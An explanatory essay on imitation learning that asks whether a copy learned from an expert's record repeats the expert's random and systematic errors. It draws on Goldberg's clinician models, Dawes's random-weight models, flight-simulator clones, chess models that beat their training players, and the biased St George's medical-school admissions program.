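# Copying an expert from observed behaviour: whether the copy repeats the expert's errors, and whether it should

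## Copying an expert from a record of what they did

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of an *expert* doing it. The expert may be a person, a group of people or another program, and need not always be right. The learned system is a *copy*, which acts or judges as the expert did. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain that the approach is appealing because people who cannot program a machine to do their job can often demonstrate the job. One early success was ALVINN, a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University with a single hidden layer of five units, which learned to drive a vehicle by mapping images to driving actions.

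Many kinds of system copy people, even though few of the engineers who build them would say that they work on imitation. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, points out that object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers.

However, a record of expert work also includes the expert's mistakes, inconsistencies and prejudices, such as a wrong key pressed in a hurry, a case decided one way in March and the other way in May, or a bias the expert never noticed. Osa and colleagues list "What should we imitate?" among the questions a designer has to answer, because recordings include unnecessary motions that a learner should leave out. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of recent methods, warn that imperfect experts can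 put bias or errors into the data, which a learner may then reproduce.

### Why experts show what they do

Much skilled work is hard to explain, so we can't always learn it by asking the expert, even though that would be easier than working from a record of what they did. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that people use but can't put into words is called *tacit knowledge*. The usual example is recognising a face, which almost everyone can do but almost nobody can explain.

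In the newspaper column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?*, O'Connor discusses Polanyi's remark alongside a much older attempt to get round the problem. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto American factory floors to observe, time and record every stage of every job. Workers had learned their methods by word of mouth, or by watching others without noticing that they were learning, and Taylor wanted those methods written down.

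Machine learning offered a way to copy experts without first writing down their knowledge. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, gives the example of the large gantry cranes that move containers between dock and ship on a swinging rope. Some operators did this far better than others, and better than the automated systems of the day, but could not explain what they were doing. When introspection fails, Sammut writes, "we ask to be shown how". He dates the first demonstration to 1990, when Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie built a program that copied people balancing a pole. Later work included autopilots learned from the logs of people flying a simulator. Sammut adds that skilled operators usually know their goals and sub-goals, but cannot describe the routine they use to achieve each one.

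Employers applied the idea to office work in 2026. In April Meta told its US staff that software on their computers would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to help train agents that carry out work tasks (*Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, a Reuters report carried by the Khaleej Times, 2026). Meta halted the programme on 22 June while it investigated how sensitive staff data had become readable to anyone in the company (*Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, The Next Web, 2026). It is unclear whether any model learned from the recordings, though a Meta manager said in July that the latest models had not (*Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, NDTV). In June 2026 the investment firm Bridgewater described a model for a narrower task, which it had fine-tuned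 (trained further, from an existing model) on its investors' judgements.

*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from Bridgewater and Thinking Machines, is also a rough test of how much of an expert's knowledge is tacit. The team chose six filtering tasks from investors' daily work, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor or finding where the boilerplate begins in an email. The investors found these tasks trivial but got stuck when they tried to explain their decisions. Gemini, Claude and GPT models averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by the experts raised the average to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. The fine-tuned model reached 84.7%.

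The team thinks the last step captured what words could not convey. That may be right, but the step before it was larger and consisted entirely of words. One improvement came when the task pushed the experts to explain that a small company's stock-market listing is relevant to finance but doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies. Some knowledge that looks tacit is probably knowledge that nobody has yet asked for in the right way, and fine-tuning on examples picks up both this and truly tacit knowledge without distinguishing them. The figures come from interested parties, since the post appeared on the site of the company whose training service Bridgewater used.

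### What a learner takes from the record

Suppose an accounts clerk looks at incoming invoices and for each one presses one of three buttons: pay, hold, or phone the supplier. Her employer keeps a log of what she does and wants a program that copies her.

A *demonstration* is a record of situations and the actions that the expert took in them. Here it is the log, which lists each invoice with the button the expert pressed. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write such a data set as pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), where s is the situation and a is the action. They use "observations" only for records that show how the situation changed but not what the expert did to change it.

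A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s). For a large invoice from a new supplier, the clerk's policy might be to hold with probability 95%, phone with 3% and pay with 2%. The log doesn't contain these percentages. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a vehicle at a crossroads, where the record contains only the choice "turn right", but a fuller account would give an 80% chance of turning right and a 20% chance of turning left. A learner has to estimate the probabilities from many similar cases. In most real logs no case occurs twice, so the estimates depend heavily on which cases the learner treats as similar.

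*Behavioural cloning* means learning a policy by supervised prediction of the expert's action from the situation. Training searches for the policy that minimises the prediction loss

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

which is the average penalty, over N recorded cases, for having given a low probability to what the expert in fact did. (For actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle, the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action often does the same job.) Suppose that the copy already has the clerk's percentages. When the log shows "hold", the penalty is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. When it shows "pay", the penalty is −log 0.02, or about 3.9. Given plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the copy gives each action the share that the expert gave it in that kind of situation. No term in the formula depends on whether paying was a good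 idea.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes something else from the same log. It means inferring the goal that would explain the expert's behaviour, and then acting on that goal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis put the contrast as "why" against "how". The goal takes the form of a reward function R, which assigns a number to each situation or action according to how desirable it is. In its simplest form the method looks for an R under which the expert does at least as well as anyone could:

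V_R(expert's policy) ≥ V_R(π) for every other policy π,

where V_R is the total reward that a policy can expect to collect. From the clerk's log such a method might infer how much she minds fraud, late payment and time on the telephone. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds behaviour that earns a high reward, then produces the policy. The attraction is that a goal can travel to places where the recorded actions make no sense. Osa and colleagues cite a four-legged robot whose designers recovered from expert demonstrations a cost function for placing its feet; with that in hand, the robot could plan its steps on different terrain. The method has its own difficulty, which is that more than one goal will usually fit the same record.

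Some copies don't fit exactly into either category. Bridgewater's team trained its model with reinforcement learning but did not infer the investors' goals. The labels on the documents still determined which answers counted as right, so in that respect the model is close to behavioural cloning.

The two methods also treat an expert's error differently. Suppose the clerk means to hold an invoice but presses "pay". Behavioural cloning treats that press as one more action to predict. Inverse reinforcement learning treats it as evidence of what she wants, perhaps that she cares about prompt payment, unless the method allows for an expert who sometimes acts against her own goal. To allow for that, the method needs some idea of what counts as an error.

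### Three standards for calling an action an error

An error is a departure from a standard, so counting the errors in a log requires choosing a standard first. There are at least three options: what the expert intended at that moment, what the expert would endorse on reflection, and what achieves the goal. Here, *intended procedure* means the method the expert was trying to follow or would endorse on reflection, which may differ both from everything the expert did and from what achieves the goal.

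The three often agree, but they are separate, and an example from the clerk's log shows how they can differ. An invoice for $5,400 arrives from a new supplier. Holding it costs the firm $60 in late fees and complaints, while phoning the supplier costs $15 of the clerk's time. Either step would expose a fraud. Paying at once costs nothing extra if the invoice is genuine, but loses the firm $5,400 if it is not.

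The clerk habitually holds large invoices from new suppliers. She means to hold this one too, but she presses the wrong button and pays it. If she had time to think, she would admit that the habit is wasteful. She believes that one in a hundred such invoices is fraudulent, which makes the expected loss from paying at once $54. That is slightly better than holding the invoice but much worse than making a phone call, so on reflection she would phone. In fact only one in a thousand is fraudulent, so the expected loss from paying is $5.40, and paying is the cheapest option.

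The recorded action is an error by the standard of her intention at that moment, because she meant to hold. It is also an error by the standard of her considered view, but so is holding. It was the right action for the firm's goal of keeping costs down, and she would have done worse by following either her habit or her better judgement. A copy could reproduce the log, restore what she meant to do or improve her reasoning. Any of these copies could be said to have learned from her, but they would not all choose the same action.

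Each standard has weaknesses. Intention is clear enough when the expert chooses between three labelled buttons. It is less clear for Sammut's crane operators, who know that they want the container on the deck but have no conscious knowledge of the movements that put it there. There may be no answer to whether an operator intended a particular twitch of the lever, and then the intention standard applies to the sub-goal but is little help in judging the twitch.

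The reflective standard depends on what the expert knows while reflecting. If the clerk learns the true rate of fraud, she may well decide that paying at once is best after all. The more she learns, the closer her considered view comes to the third standard, unless she cares about something the firm's costs leave out, such as not treating honest new suppliers as suspects. In that case the disagreement is about whose goal counts, which more information won't settle.

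Under the goal standard, we have to decide how to treat luck. If this invoice had been the one in a thousand that was fraudulent, paying it would have cost the firm $5,400 but would still have been the best bet on the facts available. Judging by results would mark sound decisions as errors whenever they turned out badly. It is better to judge an action by its expected result, but that requires figures the log may not contain, such as the true rate of fraud.

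Reports of a copy's performance often leave the standard unstated. Bridgewater's "accuracy" is the share of documents on which the model's label matched the investors' label. This measures agreement with the expert, which amounts to agreement with the goal only if the investors are right about what is worth reading. The post reports no test of whether the selected documents led to better investments. The team did use something like the reflective standard in one place. Its first labels came from non-experts at outside vendors and were often wrong, so the team trained a model on them and had its own experts recheck only the examples where the model disagreed with the label it had trained on.

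### Slips and mistakes, random and systematic errors

Two older distinctions help to classify the errors. One comes from the psychology of human error, chiefly from Donald Norman and James Reason. In a *slip*, the action departs from what the person intended at that moment. In a *mistake*, the person acts as intended, but the plan is wrong. The clerk slips when she pays an invoice that she meant to hold, and she makes a mistake when she holds every large invoice from a new supplier because she overestimates the risk of fraud.

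The standard of intention reveals slips but not mistakes, because a person who makes a mistake does exactly what she meant to do. Finding mistakes requires one of the other two standards. People tend to catch their own slips because the result differs from what they had in mind. They don't have that cue when they make a mistake, and an expert may defend it when someone points it out.

The other division comes from the theory of measurement. *Random error* varies when the same case comes up again. *Systematic error* recurs in the same kind of case, so that an observer could predict it from the case. For a numerical judgement the division can be written as a sum:

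judgement = correct value + systematic error + random error,

where the random part averages out to zero over many repetitions. Suppose that a house is worth $300,000 and an appraiser, who sees the file three times without recognising it, values it at $310,000, $322,000 and $328,000. The average is $320,000. Taking three valuations as enough for illustration, the systematic error is $20,000 too much, and the random errors are −$10,000, +$2,000 and +$8,000. With a choice between buttons there is nothing to average, but the idea carries over: if the wrong choice follows predictably from the type of case, the error is systematic.

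Anyone can measure the inconsistency in an appraiser's repeated judgements, here the scatter in the three figures, without knowing what the house is worth. Measuring bias also requires a standard, which someone has to choose. The appraiser's $20,000 bias exists only relative to the $300,000 chosen as the house's value.

Whether an error looks random also depends on what the record contains. If the clerk grows careless after four in the afternoon, her late errors are partly predictable from a log that includes the time of day, but look random without it. Pooling records from several people has a similar effect. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use a definition in which "the expert" may be any number of agents taken together. If one clerk always holds and another always phones, a single log that doesn't record who acted will make them look like one erratic person.

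Slips are often random and mistakes often systematic, but the reverse also happens, as the example of the clerk can show.

| | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Slip** | Her finger now and then lands on the button next to the one she wants. | One type of invoice opens a screen with the buttons in reverse order, and she keeps pressing "pay" for "hold" there. |
| **Mistake** | She judges a supplier's honesty by impression. The same file strikes her as suspicious one day and harmless the next, and she acts accordingly. | She overrates fraud among new suppliers and holds all their large invoices. |

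The systematic slip is the least familiar of these. Norman collected one from a person who was counting pages at a copying machine and continued after ten with "jack, queen, king". A strong habit took over from a weaker sequence that began the same way. Such slips recur whenever the same two routines overlap, though the person never intends them.

A log mainly helps distinguish the table's columns, which is awkward for someone who wants to build a copy. With enough similar cases, a learner can estimate how predictable an action is, and so tell a habit from an accident. But the rows differ in what the clerk had in mind, which the log doesn't record. Her trouble with the reversed buttons and her distrust of new suppliers both appear in the log as a regular link between a kind of invoice and a button.

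Experiments and some mathematics can show which of the expert's errors survive training, which disappear, and whether the copy makes new ones. Which errors the copy should repeat depends on what it is for. A firm that wants its invoices handled well is better off without the clerk's errors, but a firm that wants to know how well its new fraud checks will work with real clerks needs a simulated clerk that makes them.

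## Random errors, which a copy can remove

A copy can be more accurate than the expert it learned from, even if it never sees a correct answer. Suppose a program learns from the appraiser who valued the same $300,000 house at $310,000, $322,000 and $328,000, by minimising the squared difference between its figure and hers. Because the three files are identical, it does best by giving her average, $320,000, every time. Its error is always $20,000, while hers were $10,000, $22,000 and $28,000. With errors in thousands of dollars, the squared errors average 456 for the appraiser and 400 for the program. The difference of 56 is the variance of her answers. The remaining 400 is the square of her bias, and training on more of her valuations won't reduce it.

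The outcome is less certain with real experts, because a simple copy may lose some of their skill along with their random errors. By 1970, psychologists could measure both effects.

### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used judgements that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They based their ratings on each patient's profile of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. All the patients already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

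For each clinician he fitted a linear model, a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. In today's terms this is behavioural cloning with a very small model. Psychologists call it bootstrapping, which means something different in statistics.

Goldberg had reason to expect the models to do well. A clinician "has his days", he wrote, and boredom, fatigue or distraction can lead him to rate the same profile differently on different occasions, whereas a formula always gives it the same rating. But there was also reason to expect the models to do badly. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis lay in the pattern of the scores, so that a high score on one scale could mean different things depending on the others. A weighted sum cannot express such patterns, so the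 models would lose any real skill clinicians had at reading them.

The measure of success was validity, the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, which is 0 for worthless ratings and 1 for perfect ones. The typical clinician scored .28 and the typical model .31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the clinician they were based on, and no clinician did much better than their own model.

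A formula can look good on the cases used to build it, so Goldberg also built the models on some of the profiles and tested them on the rest. When he used half the profiles to build them, 86% of the models were still more accurate than the experts they copied. When he used only a tenth, or 86 profiles, 72% were.

### When the model wins

The result depends on four quantities, which Goldberg took from earlier work by Hammond, Hursch and Todd, in a form due to Tucker. Let Yₑ be the true diagnosis and Yₛ the clinician's rating, both scaled to have a variance of 1. Fit a linear formula to each of them, using the same 11 scores, and split each into a predicted part and a leftover:

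Yₑ = Ŷₑ + eₑ and Yₛ = Ŷₛ + eₛ.

- Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnosis and its best linear prediction, Ŷₑ. It measures how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the clinician's rating and its best linear prediction, Ŷₛ. It measures how well a weighted sum can predict the clinician.
- G is the correlation between the two predictions, Ŷₑ and Ŷₛ. It is high when the clinician weights the scores much as the best formula would.
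- C is the correlation between the two leftovers, eₑ and eₛ. It is positive when the clinician notices something true about the patients that a weighted sum can't express.

The predicted part of the diagnosis has a standard deviation of Rₑ, and its leftover has one of √(1−Rₑ²). The same goes for the rating, with Rₛ in place of Rₑ. The leftovers from a least-squares fit don't correlate with the scores, so they don't correlate with either prediction. The clinician's validity, rₐ, therefore has only two parts:

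rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²).

The model of the clinician keeps Ŷₛ and throws eₛ away. A weighted sum predicts it perfectly, so Rₛ becomes 1, the second part disappears, and the model's validity is rₘ = G·Rₑ. Subtracting one validity from the other gives the model's advantage:

Δ = rₘ − rₐ = G·Rₑ·(1−Rₛ) − C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²).

The first term is what the model gains by being consistent. The second is what it loses by leaving out anything the clinician knew that doesn't fit a weighted sum. If C is zero, the model predicts better than the clinician whenever the clinician's weighting has some validity and Rₛ is below 1.

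Averaged over the clinicians, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The gain was .68 × .46 × .23, or .072, and the loss was .08 × .89 × .64, or .046. The net gain was therefore .026, which agrees with the observed difference of .028 apart from rounding. So the clinicians had some skill that the formula missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than that skill raised it.

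Even a clinician who applied a complicated rule with perfect consistency would have an Rₛ below 1, because a weighted sum would not predict the ratings exactly. If that rule was worthless, the equation would treat its effects in the same way as random error. The model removes every departure from a fixed weighting, random or not, and only repeated ratings of the same profiles would show how much of the departure was random.

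In this task, the best linear formula for the diagnosis itself had a validity of .46, which is .18 above the typical clinician. Removing the clinicians' inconsistency closed only .03 of that gap. The other .15 came from the clinicians giving the scores the wrong weights, which the models copied.

Goldberg then averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each profile. The averages had a validity of .35, but a linear model fitted to them scored only .33. Modelling no longer helped because averaging had already removed most of the random error. Clinicians seldom lapse on the same profile, so their lapses largely cancel out. Rₛ rose from .77 to .89, which cut the gain from modelling to about .036. C also rose, from .08 to .13, because with less scatter in the ratings, the clinicians' shared insight made up more of what the linear model didn't capture. Losing that insight lowered the model's validity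 by about .052, which outweighed the gain.

Averaging the clinicians' ratings also did better than the typical individual model, .35 to .31. Averaging cancels lapses, and it partly cancels habits that differ from person to person. If one clinician always gives a certain score too much weight and another always gives it too little, each has a systematic error, but the average of the two may have none. But averaging requires every clinician to rate every patient, whereas a model requires the clinician only until there are enough ratings to train it.

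### Dawes and the random weights

Robyn Dawes, who also worked at Oregon, explained the success of such models much as Goldberg did. In 1971 he suggested that a judge may follow valid principles, but poorly. A model would then extract the principles, as long as the judge's lapses weren't systematically related to the information being judged. A year later, Dawes (1972) quoted this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* and said he had been wrong.

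He had changed his mind after asking a research assistant to build linear models with random weights. The assistant first scaled each variable so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome. He then drew a random number for each variable and used its absolute value as the weight. He built 10,000 models this way for each data set. On average, they did about as well as the models of the experts.

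Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) lists the validities for five sets of judgements. The last column gives the best linear weights for the data, chosen using the known outcomes.

| Judgement | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
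| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students, judged by the admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Value of an ellipse, judged by trained volunteers | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges in every row. However, random weights beat those models in three of the five rows, and equal weights did in all five. Dawes's explanation was that the exact weights matter little once their signs are right. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y give the two variables opposite priorities, but when X and Y are uncorrelated, the two sums still correlate at .80. A judge who knows whether a higher value of each variable predicts a higher or lower outcome will produce weights that predict nearly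 as well as the best ones.

The objection doesn't contradict Goldberg's equation, since a model with random weights is perfectly consistent too. It does weaken the claim that the model had distilled the clinicians' expertise. For Goldberg's data, random weights imply a G of about .65 (.30 divided by .46), against .68 for the weights learned from the clinicians, so knowing how these clinicians weighted the scores added almost nothing. They had contributed the knowledge of which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and Dawes thought experts were hard to replace in that role.

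If someone can list the relevant variables and say whether each raises or lowers the outcome, copying an expert may be unnecessary, because adding up the variables will do. Copying is more useful when nobody can write such a list, as with the crane operators who couldn't explain how they controlled a swinging load.

### How often the models win

Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios for each. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own model. Some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat their officers. Dawes also pointed out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

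The officers' judgements were the same in the exception and its reversal, and only the form of the copy changed. A copy that can't represent what the expert does will lose skill as well as noise, and the loss may look like evidence that the expert was consistent.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled the results of many such studies, covering 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers (249 tasks in the version published in 2008). The mean validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for their models. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and when the judges were less consistent or less expert. It was smaller when the judges had to work out the facts for themselves instead of reading them off a sheet.

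The .64 somewhat overstates the models' accuracy, because it was calculated by multiplying G by Rₑ on the same cases that produced the weights. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only a test on new cases can establish a model's validity. Many of the tasks were also laboratory exercises with two or three variables, which gave a skilled person little to notice beyond the weighted sum.

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out tasks in which people received feedback or could learn, arguing that people rarely get feedback in real life. This left 35 studies and 52 tasks. The models did better than the people they copied in 42 of the tasks, and their average advantage was .07. The advantage was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, so their models may have had no advantage.

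Correcting for measurement error and similar problems in a subset of the studies raised the overall advantage to .23. That figure is an estimate of what the models would gain if the measurements were free of such problems, which they aren't in practice. For a firm thinking of copying its best people, the .03 is probably the better guide. Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts apply their methods more consistently than novices do, so a copy of an expert has less random error to remove.

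### Pilots and crane operators

The flight-simulator clones test the same idea on a task where nobody knows the right variables and weights in advance. Sammut and his colleagues recorded three people who each flew the same route 30 times. The pilots took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, made two turns, lined up with the runway and landed. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the movement and the state of the aircraft, for a total of about 90,000 events. The team built a separate autopilot for each person, because people can fly the same route in different ways. For instance, one pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators.

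Each autopilot was a set of decision trees, in which the answers to a series of questions about the situation determine the action. One take-off rule amounted to pulling back on the stick, once the plane was moving, until the nose was four degrees up. A tree with enough branches can reproduce nearly every control movement in the log, including the accidental ones. The branches near the tips often rest on a handful of odd examples, and pruning removes them. The team pruned more and more heavily until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, and kept the smallest trees with which it could still fly the route.

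The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly, with few of the unnecessary movements and corrections after moments of inattention that filled the pilots' logs. Sammut calls this the *clean-up effect*, in which a copy performs more consistently, and sometimes better, than the expert it learned from. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had already seen it in their pole-balancing program. Urbančič and Bratko saw it again in 1994, when a clone outperformed the volunteer who had trained it on a simulated container crane.

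Pruning probably explains much of this, but Sammut's evidence doesn't isolate its effect. The software that connected the autopilot to the controls averaged successive settings, which would have smoothed the flying even if the trees had copied every twitch. The team also decided how far to prune by checking whether the plane could still complete its route, so the autopilots were selected partly for achieving the goal, whereas Goldberg's models were built without access to the diagnoses. Sammut gives no figures for how much smoother the autopilots were than the pilots they copied. He does report that both the flight and the crane clones coped badly with conditions that differed much from those in the recordings.

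### Sampling and most-likely choice

The appraiser's program can average three valuations, but separate actions such as "pay", "hold" and "phone" can't be averaged. The copy's behaviour then depends on how it uses the probabilities it has learned. *Sampling* means drawing actions in proportion to their probabilities, so a copy of the clerk who phones 3% of the time also phones 3% of the time. *Most-likely choice* means always taking the most probable action.

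Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove several results about the difference. They imagine k experts who all face the same kinds of situation. In each situation a randomly chosen expert supplies the action, and the learner sees the actions but not who took them. With unlimited data, a learner that minimises the usual prediction loss ends up with the average of the experts' policies:

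π̂(a | s) = (1/k) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s).

If the copy samples from this mixture, its expected reward can't exceed the best expert's, because it is the average of all the experts' expected rewards. With a single expert, the copy repeats the expert's slips and has the same expected reward.

Most-likely choice can do better. A setting called *temperature* moves the copy between sampling and most-likely choice. At a temperature of 1, the copy picks actions with the probabilities it has learned, and as the temperature falls towards zero, it settles on the most probable action. Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if most-likely choice does. They describe two situations in which this happens.

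In the first case, one expert knows the best action but sometimes acts at random. Suppose there are 20 possible actions, and 40% of the time the expert picks one of them at random. The best action then has a probability of 62%, and each of the others has 2%. A copy that samples from these probabilities is right 62% of the time, just like the expert, while a copy that takes the most likely action is always right.

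The other situation has several experts with different strengths. Suppose three experts each know a different third of the cases perfectly and guess among ten actions in the rest. Each is right 40% of the time overall. In any given case, one expert gives the right answer and the other two guess, so the right action has a probability of 40% in the mixture and each wrong action has less than 7%. Choosing the most likely action is therefore right in every case, far more often than any single expert. It works like a majority vote in which the guesses are split among too many actions to outvote the right one. Goldberg's averaging of his clinicians' judgements worked the same way, except that the votes were numbers.

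Both proofs require the experts' errors to be spread evenly over the possible actions. Real errors rarely are, and the method works only when the best action still gets more votes than any single wrong one.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three neural networks on text records of games from the website Lichess to predict what came next in a game. The first network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The networks were not given the players' ratings, a picture of the board or the rules. The team then measured each network's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three of its levels.

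At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost the same as always choosing the most likely move, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Each played better than anyone whose games it had learned from, the 1000 network by nearly 500 points. *Transcendence* elsewhere puts the 1000 network's rating closer to 1450.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Averaged over 100 games, the lower temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position, but in some positions the gain was more than five. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. The concentration of gains fits the way weak players lose. They often play sensibly for a while and then make one terrible move, but they don't all make the same one. Sampling from the learned policy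 reproduces some of these blunders. Always choosing the most likely move avoids any blunder that is less common than a sound move in the same position.

The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data weren't varied enough. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes a lot of random errors, but random errors don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. The player rated 2000 would instead know things that the player rated 1500 doesn't, and a majority vote among players can't supply an idea that few of them have.

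The team checked this by measuring how much players' moves varied within the same position. Moves varied most in the games capped at 1000, less in those capped at 1300, and least in those capped at 1500. This is the expected pattern, but the evidence covers only three sets of games, and only positions common enough to compare, mainly openings and endings. The two networks that improved both stopped near 1500, so their ratings could also reflect a limit on how well a network of this size can play from text alone.

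Lower temperatures also helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, so the effect isn't confined to chess. Zhang and colleagues showed that a copy can leave out errors, but they say this is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### When the most likely action is wrong

The same setting that removes scattered errors can make another kind worse. Suppose an expert sorts letters into four trays, and half are complaints and half refund requests. She puts 70% of the complaints (case A) in the right tray and 10% in each of the three wrong trays. She has a mistaken idea of where refund requests (case B) go, so she puts 60% of them in the same wrong tray and 40% in the right one.

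A copy that has learned these percentages exactly can use them in either of two ways:

| Share of letters in the right tray | Case A | Case B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Most-likely choice | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A copy that samples from the expert's choices is exactly as good as she is. If it always makes her most likely choice instead, it corrects all her mistakes with complaints but misplaces every refund request, including the 40% she would have got right. This makes it consistent but, on average, slightly worse than she was.

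Which setting is right more often depends on how common each case is. If a share p of the letters are complaints, sampling is right in 40% + 30% × p of the cases, and most-likely choice is right in a share p of them. Most-likely choice is therefore right more often only when more than four in seven letters are complaints. Anyone choosing between the two settings needs some idea of how often the expert's most common action is wrong, and a copy trained only on her choices can't provide this.

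## Systematic errors, which a copy keeps

If an observer could predict an expert's error from the case, a learner can predict it too, and behavioural cloning trains it to do exactly that. The accounts clerk, for example, overrates fraud among new suppliers. Say that half the large invoices in her log come from new suppliers. She holds 90% of those but only 10% of the large invoices from established suppliers, and she pays the rest. A copy that ignores whether the supplier is new can do no better than give "hold" and "pay" a probability of 50% each. Its average prediction loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. A copy that takes account of the supplier can learn the correct percentages for each group, which reduces its loss to

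−(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.33.

Learning her distrust therefore cuts the loss by more than half. The remaining 0.33 comes from the one decision in ten in which she departs from her habit, because nothing in the log predicts when she will do so. If one in ten new suppliers really were fraudulent, her caution would be justified, but the log and both losses would be the same.

The usual precautions against learning accidents don't help with systematic errors. Pruning, as in Sammut's autopilots, removes rules based on accidents that the pilot doesn't repeat. The clerk does repeat her distrust of new suppliers, so a rule that captures it will predict next month's log as accurately as this month's. More data makes the copy more faithful to her bias. If she held 12% of some group of invoices when she should have held 10%, the difference in a sample of 100 would be two invoices, which could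 easily be chance. In 100,000 invoices it would be 2,000, and a flexible learner would learn the bias.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

Staff at St George's, a London medical school, built a copy of this kind by hand. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read applications and decided whom to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors turned down about three-quarters of applicants at this stage, and about 70% of those interviewed received an offer. Most applicants' chances therefore depended on the first reading. This reading also took a lot of time, and in the 1970s Franglen began writing a program to do it.

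Franglen hoped that the program would also remove inconsistencies in how staff graded applications. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describe a careful analysis of how the staff made their choices, followed by repeated changes to the program. By 1979 its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. Franglen used no learning algorithm, but he had the same aim as behavioural cloning, agreement with the expert.

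The national application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities then had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. According to the editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Later accounts differ on the number of applicants, which IEEE Spectrum gives as 2,500, and on who was rejected, since Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, describes all 60 as non-Caucasian. The editorial is the safer source because it appeared within two weeks of the official findings.

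Those findings followed a chance discovery by Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school. He had written to the dean four times asking how the school selected its students, and the one reply he received didn't address his concerns. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an open office door in November 1986 and seeing an administrator, William Evans, entering applications. Collier asked him to record one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program produced a score of 19. When Evans changed the applicant to female and non-Caucasian at Collier's request, the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, and only the first version of the applicant would have got an interview. The 18-point gap matches the penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports, which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

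Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that could investigate breaches of the Race Relations Act. In February 1988 the commission found the school guilty of discrimination. A minister told the UK Parliament that the school had accepted the finding and revised its procedures. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

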